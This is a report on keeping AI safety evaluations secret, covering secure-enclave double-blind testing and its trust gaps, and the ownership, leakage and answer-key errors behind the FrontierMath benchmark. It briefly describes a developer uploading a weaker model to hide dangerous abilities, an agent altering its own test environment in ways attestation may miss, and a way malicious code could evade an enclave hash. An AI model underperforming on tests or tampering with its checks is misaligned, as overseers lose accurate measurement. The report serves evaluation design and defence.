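A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. Anyone can use the manufacturer's certificates to check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts the memory with a separate key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

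This protects a customer from a cloud company, but a secret test has to protect two customers from each other. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure for that:

1. The developer prepares the model's parameters and the code that runs it. The tester prepares the tasks and any scoring code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, and no other privilege.
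3. Each side asks for an attestation report, a set of hashes of the software in the enclave, signed with the chip's key. Each checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.
4. Each side uploads its secrets through an encrypted connection. The signed report contains the key for that connection, so nobody can divert the secrets to another machine.
5. Each side reviews and approves the other's code.
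6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides chose, and shuts down.

The hashes cover the whole software stack because each layer computes the hash of the next before starting it. The tester also includes a random number in its request so nobody can answer with an old report.

A hash shows only that some fixed software is running. To know what that software does, the tester needs its source code and a way to build that code into a file with the same hash. If the public can do this too, one honest outsider who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

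Both sides may also want to hide some of the code they submit in step 5. To allow this, the hidden parts may call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. For example, the list includes adding two tables of numbers but not opening a network connection. A program called syft-restrict checks that the hidden code calls only these functions, so a tester can approve code it cannot read.

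The procedure does not prove that the developer uploaded the model its customers use. A developer could upload a weaker or more cautious version, which would make a dangerous ability look smaller. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that cryptography may eventually link the tested model to the released one.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the PySyft software used in these tests, first tried the idea in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test of GPT-2 on five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology data set. GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and the five rows for UK AISI's secret questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud.

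The team timed the procedure and published no score for GPT-2. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds of that. The tester could see the model's full design, which a developer would normally want to hide. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot used only public assets, so neither side had a secret at stake.

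In August 2026, Google let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite this way, with real secrets on both sides. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from the AILuminate safety test that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a state tester, ran its own private prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its test, then gave Google a confidential report, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), and nobody published a safety score.

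Trask and colleagues call the model "frontier-class", which is a generous description. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from 13 months before the pilot, and Google had presented the model as the cheapest in its family. It ran on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need at least 13 such processors to hold it in memory. The 2024 team warned that in a larger cluster, the timing of messages between processors might reveal secrets about the model.

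The encryption slows the processor by less than 5%, and Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck. This bottleneck affects state testers because they keep adjusting their set-up. AISI designs its tests in advance but settles the final prompts and settings only after it gets access to a model. If each of 50 changes needed a new 28-minute approval, the approvals alone would take more than 23 hours.

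Agents are harder still to test in an enclave, because they need tools and target machines. The target network would have to fit inside the enclave or exchange messages with it, and a developer might worry that those messages could leak parts of the model. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would also make cyber tests safer, because it would halt if a model altered its own test environment. But the chain of hashes they describe records software as it loads, so it may miss changes an agent makes later.

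NIST has also announced a collaboration with OpenMined on tests that protect both developers and the owners of test data. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* describes it as a CAISI project.

### Whom the tester still has to trust

An enclave reduces the number of parties a tester has to trust. The tester still has to trust the chip maker, because the chip maker vouches for the signatures and its lowest-level software is secret. The tester also has to assume that the chip maker and the cloud company won't collude.

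In the Gemini pilot Google was both the developer and the cloud company, and Trask and colleagues admit to three gaps that required more trust in it:

- Google's model used some proprietary code that the team could not replace in time, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because Google's private signing keys went into each build.
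- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

Isaac and colleagues state that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The pilot supports only the weaker claim that Google could not see them as long as its uninspected code and its attestation service worked as described. That is still better than a promise, because it makes an accidental copy much less likely. To protect against a developer that deliberately cheats, someone else would have to verify the attestation report. The 2024 pilot was stronger in this respect because Microsoft and NVIDIA did the verifying.

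Mistakes in the software can also defeat an enclave. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 problems in an AI service that uses enclaves. Eight were serious enough that attackers might have bypassed the privacy protections. In one case, the system read some of its settings after computing the hash, so an insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those settings to load malicious code without changing the hash. A government would want a similar audit before it put weapons questions into an enclave.

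### When a developer needs the tasks

Developers can object that they cannot fix a problem they cannot see. AISI says that companies could strengthen their safeguards if they learned which attacks got through. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact and frequent technical sessions with both testers at critical times. Telling developers about the test method may also improve the test. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic staff who said, after an audit by the group now called METR, that they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the audit's approach.

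Bucknall and colleagues reply that testers could get much of this benefit if developers told them more about the model. Testers would waste some effort rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would stay more independent.

How much a developer needs to see also depends on the finding. To repair a safeguard, the developer needs the attack that broke it or a fresh example that works the same way. If the finding is that a model can solve expert hacking tasks, the developer has no fault to reproduce and mainly needs to know how strong the ability is. AISI already separates the tasks it uses for tuning prompts from those it uses for scoring, so it could hand over some of the tuning tasks and keep the rest.

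Holding some tasks back also lets the tester check whether a repair worked. Suppose a model gives dangerous help on 40 of 100 secret prompts, and the tester shows the developer ten of the 40. After the repair, the model refuses all ten but still helps with 24 of the other 30, so the developer has fixed the examples but left most of the weakness in place. If the tester had disclosed all 40, the model might have refused them all, and the repair would have looked complete. Even with only ten disclosed, the tester would have to replace those ten, and the retest score would still give the developer a little information about the secret prompts.

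A developer may also believe that the test is wrong, and this is harder to settle if the developer cannot see the tasks. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified only because it could read every task, and UK AISI has unknowingly given models a task that its staff had made impossible. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators whose work meets a set standard. Accreditation would give developers some reason to trust a tester, but settling a dispute over a particular task would require a referee who could read the task and the transcript.

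## FrontierMath: errors and ownership behind a private benchmark

FrontierMath is a private mathematics test run by the research institute Epoch AI, but one developer, OpenAI, could read most of its tasks. OpenAI paid for the problems, owned the original 300 and had the solutions to most of them. It also noticed more errors than it had expected. In June 2026 Epoch corrected or withdrew 42% of the problems.

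### Problems with a short answer

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 because older public tests such as GSM8K no longer separated the best models. More than 60 mathematicians worked on the original problems, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). The 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from hard undergraduate questions to the exploratory problems a doctoral student might meet. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can run code while it works, then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. An automatic check awards one point or none.

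Nobody grades the reasoning, so a model that had seen the answer in its training data would get full marks. Epoch has published only 12 of the FrontierMath problems.

In mid-2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each author spent a few weeks on a research project and condensed the result into one question. Epoch wrote beside its sample problems that AI might not solve some of the Tier 4 problems for decades.

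The best score at launch, in July 2025, was about 5%. That autumn GPT-5 Pro reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private problems (31%), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%. On the corrected set, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (40 of the 41 remaining private problems) in September.

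Astra also solved the one problem that had defeated every earlier model. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, said that AI systems used to look for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that each problem had been solved by at least one model. Tier 4 is also close to saturated in the usual sense. QbitAI reports that Fable 5 later scored 90.2%, three problems behind Astra, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

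### Who could read the problems

Epoch AI did not name OpenAI when it announced FrontierMath. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that their contract required OpenAI's permission to do that, and that OpenAI gave permission shortly before announcing its o3 model in December 2024. The higher of OpenAI's scores for o3 was at least 25%, while the previous best was under 2%.

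Epoch then named OpenAI as its funder, but only later explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems and could read the questions and solutions. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Many of the mathematicians had not known about the arrangement, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was paying.

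No held-out set existed when OpenAI reported o3's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed the score was accurate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on held-out problems.

In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that opened the dispute, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One commenter wanted the promise in writing because breaking a written promise would carry more legal risk. Nobody appears to have published evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But a developer can benefit from a problem without training on it, for example by using it to choose between versions of a model.

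Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the most exact account of OpenAI's access, along with GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on each part:

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| Questions OpenAI had | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI had | 237 | 28 |
| Held out from OpenAI | 53 solutions | 20 questions and solutions |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score where OpenAI had the solutions | 52% | 25% |
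| GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the held-out part | 42% | 55% |

The Tier 4 holdout is stronger because OpenAI did not receive its questions in advance. OpenAI had every question in Tiers 1 to 3 and could have hired mathematicians to solve them. The held-out Tier 4 questions still reach OpenAI's servers whenever Epoch tests an OpenAI model.

Epoch found neither difference in the table statistically significant. The 10-point gap in Tiers 1 to 3 is about 1.4 standard errors. The 30-point gap in Tier 4 is in the opposite direction from what a leak would produce, and a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time. These scores make it very unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro had memorised all the solutions OpenAI held, but they do not rule out a partial leak. In Tiers 1 to 3, a leak would have to cover about a quarter of the 237 problems to produce a gap of two standard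 errors.

### How Epoch found the errors

After OpenAI reported issues with the test, Epoch began its own audit, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 picked out suspect problems and mathematicians then checked them individually. On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed five more from Tiers 1 to 3 and seven from Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

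Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". A small error is enough to ruin a problem that has one correct answer and no partial credit.

Expert mathematicians had vetted the problems before release, but checking an answer properly can mean redoing hours or days of work. While models solved almost none of the problems, one with a wrong answer looked the same as one that was very hard. A model's failure could suggest an error in the problem or its answer only once the model could solve most of the sound problems.

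In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated a ceiling on the share of problems that current models could solve. Those models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Epoch later found no error in 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3. The two figures may match partly by coincidence, since a model can sometimes give the expected answer to a faulty problem, but much of the apparent ceiling was probably due to errors in the answer key.

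The wrong answer keys could also help detect leaks. A model that solves a problem correctly would not give the author's mistaken answer, so a model that often gives such answers has probably seen the key. Epoch could search its old records for these matches, excluding mistakes a model might plausibly make on its own, but it does not appear to have published such a check.

### What the errors did to scores

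If a fraction *e* of the problems have wrong answer keys that a model never matches, a model with true ability *p* scores (1 − *e*)*p*, so stronger models lose more points. With 42% of the problems faulty, models with true abilities of 20% and 90% would score about 12% and 52%, shrinking the gap between them from 70 points to 41. Their order would stay the same, which fits Epoch's finding that scores rose across the board on the corrected set while the rankings changed little.

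Comparing scores from the old and new sets is riskier. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 old Tier 4 problems (38%), and Fable 5 scored 88% on the new set, 50 points higher. Removing seven problems that GPT-5.4 Pro had failed would alone raise its score to 18 out of 41, or 44%. If it had failed all 19 faulty problems, it would have solved 18 of the 29 sound ones, or 62%. About half of the apparent progress could therefore come from the repairs.

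The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* made this kind of comparison. It set Fable 5's score beside Claude Opus 4.5's early 2026 score of under 10%, which was apparently measured on the old set.

The long rise from 5% is still mostly real. Even if 38% of the first problems had been impossible, a model that scored 5% would have solved only about 8% of the others. Epoch also changed the test conditions. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 because more and more models were running out of tokens, then re-ran a selection of recent strong models.

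How easily a tester can correct old scores depends on the type of error. In January 2026 Epoch found errors in two Tier 4 problems. One was in the marking program, so Epoch could re-mark the answers it had stored. The other was in the question itself, so Epoch had to run models again, and it reran only those that had scored above 10% on the tier. A tester that keeps every answer can correct marking errors even after a developer has withdrawn the model.

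### The case against secret tests

Outsiders could not find the errors in FrontierMath because only people with permission from Epoch and OpenAI could read the whole set. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) accepts that private tests can reduce contamination but argues that they leave the curator in sole control of access, updates and scoring.

Outsiders also cannot check what a score measures. The first three Tier 4 solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not justified. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved another problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Readers would have seen only another correct answer if Epoch had not disclosed this.

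Outsiders also cannot reproduce a score. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that OpenAI reported o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool, but Epoch's own test of the model gave 11%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computing power or a different subset of the problems. A commenter from Epoch wrote under the post, "We don't actually know what the higher scores mean." If the test had been public, anyone could have checked these explanations.

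Defenders of secret tests can reply that publishing a test does not guarantee scrutiny. SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI's audit found serious faults in at least 16% of its tasks. One of FrontierMath's public sample questions was also wrong. The sample set dates from February 2025, but Epoch corrected the question only in January 2026, after several models had been giving the right answer to it as written.

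This reply shows that errors come to light when someone with enough skill and a reason to look works through the failures. Publication lets more people do so, but few may bother. The reply suggests that a tester can make up for much of the outside checking lost to secrecy by paying people to look for errors. It doesn't show that private checking works as well as publication, since FrontierMath's authors and reviewers missed errors in two problems out of five.

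### Remedies

The most useful remedy is to have independent experts, bound by confidentiality, solve a random sample of tasks without seeing the answers. If 42% of problems contain errors, the chance that ten chosen at random are all correct is about 0.4%. Solving ten problems from the lower tiers would have taken a few weeks of expert time at most. State testers could do this more easily than Epoch because they usually own their tasks, whereas Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to share its problems.

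A tester can also have models check the tasks first, as Epoch did, then send suspect ones to experts. Models can screen hundreds of tasks but may miss errors that look plausible. A state tester should run the screening models on its own machines.

Sample problems show outsiders the format and difficulty. Epoch publishes its 12 samples with full logs of models' attempts, so readers can see the prompts, tools and limits. But they reveal little about the error rate of the other 338 problems, especially if the tester picks the samples. State testers could publish samples of their cyber and programming tasks, and redacted samples of their biology tasks, in line with the STREAM reporting standard.

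Publishing retired tasks gives outsiders much more to check. Wohnig and colleagues propose that a tester replace a fixed share of its questions in every round, release the old ones for review and never use them for scoring again. Hashes published beforehand would prove that the released versions were genuine. Outsiders would find errors late, but soon enough to correct the record. UK AISI could do this with cyber tasks that every leading model now solves, unless it still needs them as anchors. It could not release hazardous biology questions. Epoch cannot release the 300 commissioned problems without OpenAI's consent, so a tester that commissions tasks from a contractor should secure the right to publish them.

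A second held-out set, such as the one Epoch kept from OpenAI, tests for leakage but does little to reveal errors, since the same process produced both sets. Tier 4's two sets have only 28 and 20 problems, so the gap between their scores would have to be nearly 30 percentage points to reach two standard errors. Government testers could use a second set when a contractor has seen part of a suite.

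Disclosing who pays, who owns the tasks and who can read them has almost no downside. Epoch has promised to tell contributors about funding and access before they take part. When xAI paid it to evaluate Grok 4, Epoch disclosed the payment and said that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish whatever it found. Epoch also charges for access to the programs that mark answers to a newer set of unsolved problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, it commits to granting that access uniformly and "not exclusively to any entity".

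State testers' funding is public, but their agreements with developers are not. The testers could publish the terms that cover access to tasks, and list the outside firms that hold copies and those firms' other clients. Irregular, for instance, helped write UK AISI's advanced cyber tasks and has also assessed an OpenAI model.

### Tests that need no secret answers

Epoch's next mathematics test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), has no answer key to leak because its 68 published conjectures were all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Anyone can inspect the questions and repeat the test.

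Checking a proof by computer is more reliable than comparing a number with an author's answer, but somebody still has to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly. In July 2026 Epoch withdrew two problems from its other set of unsolved problems because their marking programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

The new test is too hard to compare most models. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other four systems solved none. Government testers could use the same approach in cybersecurity, as Irregular does with FrontierCyber, because a working attack on real software proves success. In biology, proving success would take a laboratory experiment, which is slow and may be unsafe if the procedure is dangerous.
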